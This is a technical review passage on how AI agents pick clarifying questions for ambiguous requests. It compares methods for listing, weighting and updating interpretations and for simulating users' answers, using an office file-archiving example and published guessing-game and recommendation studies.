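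The measure rewards lists that divide evenly, even when a less even list would better match what users have in mind. If 80% of players think of a mammal, a list that is 80% mammals reflects them accurately, but "Is it a mammal?" scores only 0.72 bits on it, compared with 1 bit on a list that is half mammals. Kobalczyk and colleagues want an even spread over everything that fits the clues, so the measure suits their purpose. It is less informative for an office agent, whose users probably favour some meanings over others.

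### Merging interpretations that mean the same thing

A varied list can still contain the same meaning twice in different words. Suppose the model lists each calendar interpretation of the archive request twice and each fiscal one once, and the agent gives all six entries equal weight. "Calendar or fiscal?" then splits the list four to two and scores 0.92 bits, while "Move or copy?" splits it three to three and scores 1 bit. The agent prefers "Move or copy?" only because of the duplicates, since both questions would score 1 bit without them.

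Duplicates do less harm if they share the weight of the original. Splitting the 0.4 for "calendar, move" evenly between two rewordings leaves a question's score unchanged if both rewordings lead to the same answers. But the entropy of the list rises from 1.85 to 2.25 bits, so an agent that stops asking once entropy is low enough may ask too many questions.

Comparing text letter by letter catches only exact repeats, so whole sentences need to be compared by meaning. Exact matching is difficult even with animal names. Choudhury and colleagues used it to mark guesses and had to add alternative names by hand, such as "dassie" for the rock hyrax.

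Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, decide whether a request needs clarifying by comparing the answers a user might give to a clarifying question. Their method, INTENT-SIM, has a language model write one such question and then answer it ten times as the user. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, groups the answers that match in meaning. Each group's share of the answers becomes its probability, and the entropy over the groups measures how ambiguous the request is.

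One example is translating the sentence "There, on the trunk" into French. The model's clarifying question is what type of trunk it is. Three of the five answers shown describe the back of a car, and two describe a storage chest. The entropy would be 2.32 bits if each answer counted as a separate meaning, but it is 0.97 bits when answers with the same meaning are grouped.

Zhang and Choi treat two answers as equivalent if either implies the other, which may be too loose for some requests. "Move the files to the archive" and "copy the files to the archive" both imply "put the files in the archive". If someone gave that vaguer answer, it could match both and put them in the same group, hiding the difference the agent needs to ask about.

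They convert the number of repeats into a probability, while Choudhury and colleagues discard repeats and weight the remaining names equally. Both choices fit the way the samples were drawn. With independent samples, repeats show which interpretations are likely under the model, although the van Gogh result suggests that the model is overconfident. In a list meant to have no repeats, a duplicate is just a mistake.

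### How long the list should be

A longer list gives a more accurate estimate of how users' answers would divide. Suppose half of the users who might send a request would answer "yes" to a question, which makes the question worth 1 bit. If the agent draws *N* interpretations independently from what those users mean, the share that implies a "yes" will typically differ from one half by √(0.25 ÷ *N*), and the question's estimated score will be somewhat below 1 bit on average.

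The last column below shows how often the agent would choose a worse question, which splits users 75 to 25 and is worth 0.81 bits. These figures assume that the two questions are about unrelated things and the agent breaks ties at random.

| Interpretations | Typical error in the share | Average score of the even question | Chance of choosing the worse question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 34% |
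| 10 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 9% |

With five interpretations, there is a 6% chance that all of them predict the same answer to the best possible yes-or-no question, which would make it seem to provide no information. Still, choosing the worse question here loses only 0.19 bits of information. Using 20 interpretations instead of 5 quadruples the number of simulated answers, so it may not be worthwhile when mistakes do little harm and the agent can ask again.

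Short lists also miss rare meanings. Five independent draws have a 59% chance of missing an interpretation with a weight of 0.1, such as copying the fiscal quarter's reports. With 20 draws, the chance falls to 12%.

The tendency of short lists to look uneven also affects the diversity study. For an evenly split question, the average score rises from 0.92 bits with 10 independent draws to 0.98 with 30, even though the source of the draws hasn't changed. This effect alone could explain the rise from 0.57 to 0.60 with the diversity instruction, but the rise from 0.46 to 0.58 without the instruction is too large, so the longer lists in that case really were more varied.

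Some researchers have used very short lists. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used 5 interpretations for ambiguous factual questions, and Choudhury and colleagues aimed for at least 5 film profiles. Kobalczyk and colleagues chose questions using a list of 20 animals, then tested those questions on a separate list of 500. Over the first six turns, they ruled out more of the 500 animals than questions the model chose without scoring. Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that 20 animals represent the full range well, but they didn't repeat the test with shorter lists.

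This assumes that the request has enough plausible meanings to fill the list. "Archive last quarter's reports" has four, perhaps a few more. A model that has to produce 20 will add far-fetched ones, such as writing a summary of the reports for the company's historical archive. If the agent gives every interpretation equal weight, the far-fetched ones will influence which question it asks.

### Whether the lists match what people mean

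A long, varied list of interpretations may still not reflect what people mean by a request. This is difficult to check because, according to Zhang and Choi, collecting the true distribution of intents is intractable, and the distribution changes with time, place and personal preference. As a substitute for factual questions, they use an existing dataset that lists the possible meanings of ambiguous questions. Other annotators had answered the same questions earlier, and they treat the meaning that fits each earlier answer as a sample of what people mean.

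Without asking for clarification, GPT-3 answered 51.8% of the questions correctly under these sampled meanings, but 22.7% when every listed meaning counted equally. This suggests that some meanings are much more common than others and that the model tends to answer the common ones. If so, equal weights would exaggerate how ambiguous such questions are. However, the annotators didn't ask the original questions, so even these samples are guesses about what the askers meant.

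Zhang and Choi's test of INTENT-SIM gives some indirect evidence about simulated intents. If the simulated answers reflected what users mean, high entropy should identify the requests where clarification improves the result. They measured this with a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. INTENT-SIM scored between 0.50 and 0.63 across six combinations of model and task, though it beat three other methods in four of them. The low scores don't necessarily mean that the simulated intents were wrong, because clarification also fails to help when the model doesn't know the answer. The models, GPT-3 and two versions of LLaMA-2, are also several generations old.

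Some requests have several correct answers rather than competing meanings. Zhang and Choi classified a sample of the ambiguous factual questions by hand and found that 44% were ambiguous for this reason. For example, "When did west germany win the world cup?" has three correct answers. A list with one interpretation per year leaves out the possibility that the user wants all three. The archive worker might likewise want both quarters' reports, if the two sets overlap and the worker would rather have too many files than too few.

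Guessing games are a weak test of whether a model's list of interpretations reflects what people mean. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the list of 100 animals that Choudhury and colleagues' agent had to identify, so that test compares one model's choice of animals with another's. Their film profiles are closer to real users because o3 wrote them from 200 people's ratings, but the descriptions are still the model's. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would be to ask many people what they meant by the same ambiguous request and count how many of their answers appear on a model's list.

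## Weighting the interpretations and updating after an answer

The simplest way for a real agent to set its weights is to give every interpretation on the list the same weight. In the archive example, "Calendar or fiscal?" and "Move or copy?" then tie at 1 bit, so the agent has to pick one at random.

With the original weights, "Move or copy?" was ahead by only 0.09 bits, so picking a question at random loses little. The loss is larger when one meaning is far more common than the rest. Suppose 95% of workers mean the calendar quarter and 55% want the files moved. The question about the quarter is then worth 0.29 bits and "Move or copy?" is worth 0.99, but with equal weights they still tie. An agent that breaks the tie at random would start half the time with the question about the quarter, even though it could guess the answer correctly 95% of the time.

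Wrong weights can do more harm than equal ones, because overconfidence tends to cause mistakes rather than the unnecessary questions that equal weights tend to cause. In a finance department, half the requests might be about the fiscal quarter while the agent is 95% sure that the user means the calendar quarter. The agent would then value a question about the quarter at 0.29 bits when it is really worth 1 bit, and might well archive the wrong files without asking.

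### Weights from token probabilities

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it generates. Multiplying these gives a probability for a whole phrase, which the agent could use as a weight. Kobalczyk and colleagues tried this in their animal-guessing game. One version of their agent gave the 20 animals on its list equal weights, and another used token probabilities. After each question, the model named ten animals and ranked them. It scored 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if the animal was missing. These are the average scores after ten questions:

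| Model | Equal weights | Token-probability weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 | 3.9 |

The standard errors are about 0.1, so these differences are not noise. The agent would have done better with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama if it had skipped the scoring and asked the first question the model wrote.

Kobalczyk and colleagues attribute this to bias in the model's probabilities, which favour some animals for reasons unrelated to the right answer. This bias could lead the agent to choose a poor question. Suppose "dog" has half the probability and 19 other animals share the rest. "Is it a dog?" then splits the probability evenly and scores 1 bit, compared with 0.29 bits if all 20 animals were equally likely. If the animal is a pangolin, the agent has used a question to rule out only one animal.

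The pangolin was one of the 15 animals to be guessed, which the researchers chose themselves. The others included the emperor scorpion, the manta ray and the toucan, but no dog or cat. Real players presumably think of common animals more often, so weights that favour common animals would do better against them. Another limitation is that the model wrote its candidate animals as a numbered list, which it was told to make diverse. The token probability of the seventh name is therefore the chance that it comes next after the first six, not the chance that a player has that animal in mind. So the experiment is good evidence against this way of getting weights, but weaker evidence on whether equal weights would beat accurate ones.

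Token probabilities pose another problem when the interpretations are whole sentences. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid them because they are sensitive to typos and text length. Five extra words with a probability of one half each would make a description 32 times less probable, even if the words added nothing to its meaning.

An agent that samples interpretations independently already draws the likely ones more often, so weighting each sample by its probability as well counts the probabilities twice. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would become about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03.

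### Scores stated in words

REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, asks a language model to rate how well each interpretation fits the conversation, from 0 to 10. A 10 means all the user's replies strongly support the interpretation, a 5 means they neither confirm nor deny it, and a 0 means at least one reply contradicts it. For ambiguous factual questions, the agent divides each score by the total so the weights sum to 1.

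These scores measure how well an interpretation fits the answer, not how common it is. If the worker says "fiscal", both fiscal interpretations deserve a 10 and both calendar ones a 0. The two fiscal interpretations then get 0.5 each, although moving was twice as probable as copying before the answer. The score replaces P(answer | *i*) in Bayes' rule, but the earlier weight is left out, so the agent in effect starts from equal weights over the interpretations the model listed.

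The weights also depend on how the scores are converted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe the score as a kind of log-likelihood, which suggests taking exponentials before normalising. They do this in their meal-preparation test when each interpretation is a whole set of preferences. Suppose the worker says that people will still need to open the reports from the shared folder, and the model gives the copying interpretations a 9 and the moving ones a 4. Dividing by the total gives moving a probability of 31%, while taking exponentials of the raw scores first gives it 0.7%. Bayes' rule, starting from equal weights and using the earlier answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, gives 18%. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used the two conversions in different tests, so their results don't show which is better.

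### Data on past users, and the case against equal weights

In principle, the best source of weights is a record of what earlier users meant. If 50 workers had made this request, and 20, 15, 10 and 5 of them had meant the four things in the table, those counts would give the weights in the example. People often add one to each count first, so that a meaning none of the 50 had gets a weight of about 0.02 instead of zero. But the record has to show what people meant, not what the agent did. If the agent usually guesses "calendar" and few people complain, its own guesses will make up most of the data.

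Nguyen-Hien and colleagues put 12 past users' preference profiles into the prompts that propose and score interpretations. With the profiles, an agent that tracked whole sets of preferences satisfied about half of the preferences of users outside that group, compared with about a third without them. The profiles changed which interpretations were proposed as well as how they were weighted, so the weights may explain only part of the improvement.

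The case against equal weights is that they ignore what the model knows about which meanings are likely. Zhang and Choi's results with GPT-3 suggest that some meanings are much more common than others, and a model that usually moves the calendar quarter's files may have learned that offices usually mean the calendar quarter. Kobalczyk and colleagues are more concerned about users who mean something less common.

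Equal weights are reasonable for a guessing game with arbitrary targets, but they seem too cautious for an office agent unless the only alternative is raw token probabilities. A compromise would be to average the example's weights with 0.25 each, which gives 0.325, 0.275, 0.225 and 0.175. "Move or copy?" still ranks first, but the weights are much closer to equal. None of these groups tested such a mixture.

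### Soft updates and hard deletion

However the agent sets its starting weights, it has to update them when the user answers. For example, the agent might ask "Move or copy?", a question that one worker in five misreads, when the moving interpretations have a combined weight of 0.6. If the answer is "move", Bayes' rule multiplies the weights of the moving interpretations by 0.8 and those of the copying interpretations by 0.2, then divides each by the new total, 0.56. Hard deletion instead removes the copying interpretations and rescales the rest.

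| Interpretation | Before | Bayes' rule | Hard deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, move | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Calendar, copy | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Fiscal, move | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Fiscal, copy | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 |

The entropy falls from 1.85 bits to 1.50 with Bayes' rule and to 0.92 with deletion. Deletion overstates the certainty gained, because there is still a 14% chance that the worker wants copies.

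Suppose the agent then asks "Should the originals stay where they are?", which only one worker in a hundred misreads, and hears "yes". With Bayes' rule, the probability of "calendar, copy" recovers from 0.11 to 0.71. With hard deletion, the answer contradicts both remaining interpretations, so none are left and the agent has to start again. Hard deletion is safe only if users never answer wrongly, which Kobalczyk and colleagues assume.

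When the list of interpretations is fixed, Bayes' rule needs no extra calls to the model, because the agent already predicted each interpretation's answer when it scored the question. But Bayes' rule can't add new interpretations, and if each answer rules out half of those remaining, a list of 15 shrinks to about one after four questions. Choudhury and colleagues consider full Bayesian updating impractical for language models, because an accurate result would take too many calls. So the agent needs a way to find new interpretations that fit the conversation so far.

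### Why it is not enough to leave the history in the prompt

The easiest way to update after an answer is to show the model all the questions and answers so far and ask for a new list of interpretations. This is called in-context updating, and it often goes wrong. In one guessing game reported by Choudhury and colleagues, GPT-4o mini had been told that the person to guess was male and was often associated with civil rights or social justice. It proposed 15 people, including Angela Davis and Rosa Parks, who are both women.

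Updating with Bayes' rule would have multiplied the weight of every woman by almost zero after the answer about the person's sex, and no later answer about civil rights could have made up for that. When the model generates a list, it instead writes names that seem likely given the whole prompt, and a mention of civil rights makes Rosa Parks seem likely even when an earlier line excludes her. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o regularly contradicted earlier answers in the interpretations it proposed and became too confident too early. Both problems got worse as conversations grew longer.

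They suggest two reasons. The first is that well-chosen questions cover very different topics, so the model has to combine many unrelated facts. The second is that examples in a prompt may help mainly by showing the model which familiar task it faces, which is of little use in working out one user's private wishes, because those aren't in its training data.

For an agent that follows Bayes' rule, the weight it gives an interpretation now must equal the average of the weights it expects to give after the next answer, with each answer counted by its probability. In the shared-folder example, copying has a total weight of 0.4. It rises to 0.75 after a "yes", which has probability 0.48, and falls to 0.08 after a "no", so the average is 0.4. A prompted model's weights need not meet this condition. It might give copying a weight of 0.9 with "yes" in the prompt and 0.3 with "no", for an average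 of 0.59. An agent using those numbers would expect to become more confident in copying before it had even asked the question.

A sequence with this averaging property is called a martingale. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) took this approach in *Is in-context learning in large language models Bayesian?*, and Choudhury and colleagues cite their work as showing that in-context updating differs from Bayes' rule.

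An agent can catch many of the contradictions by checking each interpretation the model proposes. Kobalczyk and colleagues turn every answer into a written requirement, and the model tests each animal on its list against each requirement. The agent rejects those that fail and asks for more until it has 20. In a separate study with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers compared no checking, one round and two rounds. The model proposed more unsuitable animals as the requirements accumulated, and the researchers concluded that filtering becomes crucial for accurate results. Checking probably works because judging one animal against one requirement is easier than satisfying ten requirements at once. But the check still relies on the model's own judgement, so it can also reject the right animal. These are old models, and newer ones may contradict earlier answers less often.

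### Filtering with a threshold

BED-LLM proposes interpretations in context, then checks them using the answer model. Choudhury and colleagues show the model the history with the latest answer first, so that it prioritizes that answer. They then reject any proposed interpretation under which one of the user's actual answers had a probability below 0.2. Interpretations that survived the previous turn stay on the list if they also fit the newest answer. All the interpretations on the list get equal weights. Without the filter, the agent found far fewer of the targets.

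Keeping the interpretations that fit the user's answer saves computation and makes the agent's beliefs more stable. Kobalczyk and colleagues' agent generates a new list of interpretations every turn, so one can disappear just because the model didn't generate it again.

A threshold treats an answer as either decisive or irrelevant. In the example where one worker in five misreads "Move or copy?", the probability of hearing "move" from someone who wants copies is exactly 0.2. The copying interpretations therefore survive, all four interpretations get a weight of 0.25, and the agent learns nothing from the answer. If the error rate were 19%, the agent would delete both copying interpretations. A threshold also fails to accumulate weak evidence. An interpretation that gives each of five answers a probability of 0.25 passes every check, although Bayes' rule would make it about a thousand times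 less probable than one that gives each answer a probability of 1.

This also affects how the agent scores questions, because expected information gain assumes that the agent will update by Bayes' rule. From equal weights and with an error rate of one in five, "Move or copy?" scores 0.28 bits. The threshold rule removes no uncertainty at that error rate, and a full bit at a slightly lower one. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their update lies between Bayesian and in-context updating. They expect it to be closer to Bayes' rule, partly because the filter often rejects many proposals and those that pass stay on the list. That seems right for guessing games, where most answers are nearly certain once the target is known, but it is less clear for questions about what someone wants, because people often answer those less predictably.

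### Rescoring and separate components

REVOIR gives interpretations graded weights instead of applying a cut-off. For factual questions, it rescores every interpretation against the whole conversation after each reply, so a later answer can change how the model interprets an earlier one. The alternative, which is closer to Bayes' rule, is to store each interpretation's score and add only the newest message's contribution. The model then has to score any newly proposed interpretation against the conversation from the beginning.

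Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two in the meal-preparation test. The share of preferences satisfied differed by at most 3.4 percentage points, and neither version was consistently better. In one of their prompts for the incremental version, they tell the model to consider all of the user's responses. Early answers would then count again at every turn unless the agent shows the model only the newest response.

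The version that splits an intent into parts keeps a separate probability for each of 16 possible preferences, such as butter over oil, and updates each one after every reply. The update is simple with odds. In the archive example, a probability of 0.6 for "move" means odds of 1.5 to 1. If one worker in five misreads the question, someone who wants the files moved is four times as likely to reply "move" as someone who doesn't. Multiplying the odds by four gives 6 to 1, or a probability of about 0.86, the same total that Bayes' rule gave the two moving interpretations in the table.

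The shortcut fails when the components are related, as with the accountants who mean the fiscal quarter and want copies. Suppose the four weights are now 0.55, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.25. The separate probabilities are still 0.7 for "calendar" and 0.6 for "move". After the answer "fiscal", updating the full list raises the probability of copying to 0.83, while updating only the component the agent asked about leaves it at 0.4. REVOIR can partly avoid this because the model rates every preference after every reply. If the model has learned how accountants work, it can lower the probability of "move" after the answer "fiscal", even though the stored probabilities don't link the two.

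## Simulating the user's answers

An agent needs the probability that a user with a given interpretation would give a particular answer, both to score a question and to update after the reply. The shared-folder example used invented probabilities of a "yes", 0.9 if the worker wants copies and 0.2 if the worker wants the files moved. A real agent gets these probabilities from its answer model.

If the numbers are wrong, the agent can choose a poor question and then misread the reply. Suppose most workers say "yes" because it seems safer, so the true probabilities of a "yes" are 0.95 and 0.7. The agent expects the question to provide 0.38 bits of information, but it provides only 0.08. After a "yes", the agent raises the probability of copying from 0.4 to 0.75, even though slightly more than half of the workers who say "yes" want the files moved.

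### Five answer models

The method that takes the least compute is to ask the model about all the possibilities at once. Uncertainty of Thoughts, by Hu and colleagues, does this with one prompt that contains the conversation, the question and every remaining possibility. The model sorts the possibilities into those that would lead to an affirmative answer and those that would lead to a negative one. An answer can be affirmative without the word "yes", so "I already vomited twice" is an affirmative answer to "Did you vomit?"

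The model must put each possibility into exactly one group, so it can't express doubt. It would presumably put the copying interpretations under "yes" to the shared-folder question and the moving ones under "no". The question would then score 0.97 bits, the same as "Move or copy?", instead of 0.38. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that not having a fever doesn't completely rule out COVID-19. They suggest converting replies into probabilities but leave this for later work.

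Kobalczyk and colleagues instead get a separate answer for each pair of animal and question, using a prompt that tells the model to check its own answer. They filter the list of animals with the same prompt, testing each animal against every earlier answer, and these tests soon outnumber the simulated answers. Before the tenth question, testing 20 animals against nine earlier answers takes 180 tests. They ran two rounds, or about 360 tests, compared with 100 simulated answers for the five candidate questions.

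When the task is to write a program, the agent can run the candidate programs instead of asking a model. Kobalczyk and colleagues tried asking the user either to confirm or reject a statement about what the program should return for some input, or to supply the right output for a given input. The "user" in these experiments was also a program, the benchmark's reference solution, so its answers were consistent in a way that a person's might not be. Someone who wants a sorting function may well give the wrong output for an awkward input.

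An office agent could do something similar with a dry run, working out which files each interpretation would archive and then asking "Should January's sales report be archived?" The answer is yes if the worker means the calendar quarter and no if they mean the fiscal one, and the agent can predict this without a language model. However, this assumes that the worker remembers when the fiscal year starts.

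BED-LLM takes the probability of each permitted reply directly from the model, so it needs only one call for each combination of interpretation and question. For film preferences, Choudhury and colleagues give each question five options, the last of which is always "none of the above".

Sampling replies is less precise. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, which means 0.47 bits of noise. Five sampled replies would all agree 59% of the time, which would make the answer look perfectly predictable. On average, the noise estimated from five replies would be only 0.32 bits.

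The model's probability for an answer also reflects what the model hasn't learned. If it hasn't learned whether pangolins have teeth, it may give "yes" a probability of 0.5, even though a player thinking of a pangolin might know the answer. This is harmless for scoring, because an agent without information about which animals have teeth can't learn much from the reply. Confident mistakes are more harmful, because they make the agent rule out the right animal.

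REVOIR has the model play the user and write a reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulate one reply to each question under each interpretation, so 5 interpretations and 5 questions require 25 replies. The prompt describes a "brilliant laconic user" who packs as much relevant information as possible into one short sentence. If the question doesn't apply, the simulated user says it is irrelevant.

A written reply can include things that a fixed list of options leaves out, but a single reply doesn't show how much the answers would vary. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so they get roughly the model's most probable reply. The next step, when the model rates how well each interpretation fits that reply, can bring back some of the uncertainty.

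For 20 interpretations and 5 questions, the five methods compare as follows:

| Answer model | Work for one turn | Result for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt sorts the list | 5 model calls | Yes or no |
| Separate self-checked answers | 100 model calls, more if the check is a separate call | Yes or no |
| Running candidate programs | 100 program runs | The program's output |
| Probabilities read from the model | 100 model calls, with almost no text to generate | A probability for each permitted reply |
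| One written reply | 100 model calls, each producing a sentence | A sentence |

These figures leave out the checks on new interpretations and, for REVOIR, updating the weights after each simulated reply. The sorting prompt uses a twentieth as many calls as generating each answer separately, but each call is longer and the model has to judge 20 possibilities at once.

### Interpretation first or answer first

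These methods all start from an interpretation and predict the reply. A language model can also predict the worker's reply without being told what the worker means, then infer the meaning from that reply. Both approaches give a joint model, which assigns a probability to every combination of meaning and reply.

For consistent probabilities, the order makes no difference, because

P(meaning) × P(reply | meaning) = P(reply) × P(meaning | reply)

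A language model's outputs don't have to satisfy this equation, because the four quantities come from four different prompts. Take the earlier case of a prompted model that gives copying a probability of 0.9 after a "yes" to the shared-folder question and 0.3 after a "no". If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.48 when asked directly, these are the two joint models:

| | Interpretation first | Answer first |
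|---|---|---|
| Copy, "yes" | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Copy, "no" | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Move, "yes" | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Move, "no" | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Total for copying | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Expected information gain | 0.38 bits | 0.29 bits |

The answer-first model derives the total for copying from the question, so a different question would probably give a different total, as if the agent's current beliefs depended on what it was about to ask. Choudhury and colleagues point out that the theory of experimental design does not allow this dependence, and that the answer-first model will generally have it.

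Their main criterion for choosing between the two is which conditional distribution the designer trusts the model to get right. The agent only needs samples of whatever the model generates first, but it needs probabilities for whatever comes second, because it has to calculate an entropy. Language models are good at writing long texts, but the entropy of a long text is hard to estimate and is a poor measure of real uncertainty, since the same idea can be worded in many ways. So the model should generate whichever is simpler second.

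If the interpretations are paragraphs about someone's taste in films and the replies are single letters, the agent should start with the interpretation. Starting with the reply makes more sense when the replies are complicated and the unknown is simple. Suppose the agent only needs to know whether the worker means the calendar or the fiscal quarter, and it asks "What are the reports for?" It could generate several plausible replies and read the probability of "fiscal" after each one.

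A designer who starts from interpretations can set their weights directly, for example from records of past requests. Starting from answers instead lets the designer use another source of replies, such as a record of what people typed when the agent last asked this question.

Choudhury and colleagues also consider how the agent will update its beliefs when the real reply arrives. The interpretation-first score assumes the agent will use Bayes' rule, while the answer-first score assumes it will add the reply to the prompt and ask the model for interpretations again. The answer-first score may therefore be more faithful for an agent that updates by prompting the model again. They make an exception for long conversations, where the interpretation-first score may still guide the agent better because the model's beliefs in the early turns aren't meaningful enough to score.

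They compared both orders in their guessing games, using six models and three categories of target. The interpretation-first version found more targets in all 18 combinations. With GPT-4o, it identified 93 of 100 animals and 64 of 100 miscellaneous things, while the answer-first version identified 70 and 26. In four combinations, the answer-first version did worse than a model that asked questions without scoring them.

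The two versions differed in more than order. The answer-first agent generated names one at a time, with the same prompt that produced so many van Goghs, and Choudhury and colleagues say that this overconfidence hurt its results. The interpretation-first agent used a varied list with equal weights. The experiment is good evidence for their whole method, but we can't tell from it how much of the gap is due to the order. Still, one advantage of putting interpretations first is that you can replace the model's own weights.

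### Whether to include the conversation so far

Uncertainty of Thoughts and REVOIR include the earlier questions and the user's answers in the prompt for the answer model, whereas BED-LLM leaves them out.

Choudhury and colleagues argue that an interpretation often contains everything needed to predict the answer. A model told that the hidden animal is a pangolin doesn't also need the player's earlier answer that it is a mammal, and the extra text can only make its prediction worse. They tested this with five models in the three categories. Leaving out the conversation history improved results in 13 of the 15 combinations and raised the average success rate from 64.1% to 68.6%. Most of the differences were small compared with their margins of error, but such a consistent pattern was unlikely to arise by chance.

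The conversation history should stay in the prompt if the interpretation leaves out something relevant that the user has said. The interpretation "Copy the fiscal quarter's reports" is enough to predict the answer to "Move or copy?", but not to "Should I include drafts?" If the user has already said "everything in that folder", the prompt should include that. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of an unknown that is only a yes or no, such as whether to reject a hypothesis. The model can't predict the next measurement from the verdict alone, so it also needs the earlier data.

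The history can also show how a particular person answers questions. A worker who has replied "whatever you think" twice will probably do so again, whichever quarter they mean. None of the four archive interpretations includes that information.

### How real users answer

A yes-or-no answer model leaves out an obvious reply, "I don't know". Suppose a third of workers say they aren't sure when asked "Calendar or fiscal?", whichever quarter they mean. That reply provides no information about which they mean, so the question's score falls by a third, from 0.88 bits to 0.59. But perhaps only workers who mean the calendar quarter would be unsure, because anyone who means the fiscal quarter knows the term. In that case, "I'm not sure" is as informative as "calendar", and the question still scores 0.88 bits. The answer model therefore has to predict how likely workers are to be unsure under each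 meaning.

The standard replies in these systems don't quite cover this case. BED-LLM's "None of the above" is for users whose preference isn't among the options, and REVOIR's "That is irrelevant" is for questions that don't apply.

People also volunteer information. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a doctor asks whether the patient has a fever, and the patient says it has been high for two days. The office worker might answer "Move or copy?" with "Copy them, I need February to April for the auditors", which also identifies the quarter. An answer model that only allows "move" and "copy" would underrate the question if many workers replied like this. Other replies are incomplete. "Just get them out of the way" only suggests moving, but a model that sorts replies strictly into yes or no would have to treat it as a definite answer.

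Some users change their minds, but all four methods assume one fixed intention. A worker might answer "move", then realise from the question about the shared folder that colleagues still need the files, and decide to copy them instead. An agent that deletes contradicted interpretations would already have removed the copy interpretation. REVOIR would score both the old and the new intention badly, because each contradicts one of the replies. One remedy would be to return a few percent of the weight to the other interpretations before each update.

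The simulated users in the tests are easier to deal with than real users, who may tire of questions or reconsider their earlier answers. In the games run by Choudhury and colleagues, the model playing the user does neither, because it is given only the hidden target and the current question, with no record of earlier questions or answers.

### Comparing simulated users with people

Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 to play the user, and human evaluators checked a 10% sample of the interactions from each dataset. The evaluators judged GPT-4's answers during the conversation to be accurate 93.7% of the time in guessing games, 94.4% in medical diagnosis and 92.9% in troubleshooting. They found no errors in its final verdicts on whether the questioner had succeeded.

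These rates are high for single answers, but errors add up over a whole game. If errors are independent, a simulated user that is right 93.7% of the time has only a 52% chance of answering ten questions without a mistake. An agent that rules out everything inconsistent with an answer could therefore lose the target in almost half of such games. The check also measured whether GPT-4's answers were correct, not whether people would have given them. A patient, for example, may be wrong about their own symptoms or describe them vaguely.

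Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user's decisions with those of people. In their test with ambiguous factual questions, GPT-4o mini plays a user with a particular meaning in mind. In one version, this user also decides whether to accept the agent's final answer. The researchers recruited nine people from their university and analysed eight sets of responses. Each participant read the intended meaning and the finished conversation, imagined having asked the original question, and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The simulated user made the same decision as people in 72 of 89 conversations:

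| | Simulated user satisfied | Simulated user not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| People satisfied | 64 | 10 |
| People not satisfied | 7 | 8 |

The simulated user agreed with people in 72 of the 89 conversations (81%). People were satisfied in 74, so a simulated user that accepted every answer would have agreed with them slightly more often. The simulated user's acceptances were fairly reliable (people agreed with 64 of 71), but its rejections were not (8 of 18). Nguyen-Hien and colleagues attribute six of the 10 overly strict rejections to answers that looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning. A real user might miss the same conflict, especially if they asked because they didn't know the answer.

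People also disagreed with one another. All eight sets included the same ten conversations, and the verdicts were unanimous for only six. So even a perfect simulation of one person would often disagree with another person.

The participants also checked the model that grades final answers. They compared pairs of answers to the same question 96 times and saw no difference in quality in 39 cases. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher grade 41 times, or 72%. This is better than chance (95% confidence interval 59% to 82%), but the grades could easily rank two methods in the wrong order when their grades are similar.

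Neither part of the study tested the answer model, because neither compared simulated replies to clarifying questions with replies written by people. To make that comparison, researchers could give people an intention and ask them the agent's questions. If the model predicts a "yes" with probability 0.9 in each of a hundred cases, people should say yes in about ninety of them. An answer model could fail this test even if its simulated users accept and reject the right final answers.

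### When the same model plays both sides

Many experiments use the same model to choose the questions and to play the user. This makes the test circular, because the agent's predictions and the user's answers can contain the same mistakes. In an animal-guessing game, for example, the answer might be the rock hyrax, which looks like a rodent but is more closely related to elephants. If the model misclassifies it as a rodent, the simulated user answers "yes" to "Is it a rodent?", as the agent predicted. The hyrax remains a candidate, and the agent may well win. A player who knew the animal would answer "no", and the agent would wrongly rule out the hyrax.

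In the film experiment, the model that plays the user also rates the recommended films against the hidden profile. If it misreads the profile, it may answer the questions wrongly and then give high ratings to films that fit the same misreading.

Using different models for the questioner and the simulated user removes some of this overlap. Choudhury and colleagues tried this in the guessing games and with film preferences, and their method kept its advantage in both. With film preferences, the advantage was clearest when the two models came from different families.

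In all of Hu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 played the user, while GPT-4 and four other models asked the questions. When the questioner had a complete list of possibilities, their method raised GPT-4's success rate by an average of 14.5 percentage points over direct prompting across five datasets. The average gain for the other four models ranged from 8.6 points with Claude 3 Opus to 16.4 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the method worked only because the same model asked and answered the questions, the other four should have gained little.

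A different model is still a limited substitute for a person. It was probably trained on much of the same text as the agent's model, and it is instructed to cooperate. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use different models and prompts for the agent's internal predictions and the benchmark's simulated user, but both prompts require one-sentence answers and specify the same phrase for dismissing irrelevant questions. When the agent predicts how a user would correct a wrong answer, it uses the benchmark's prompt.

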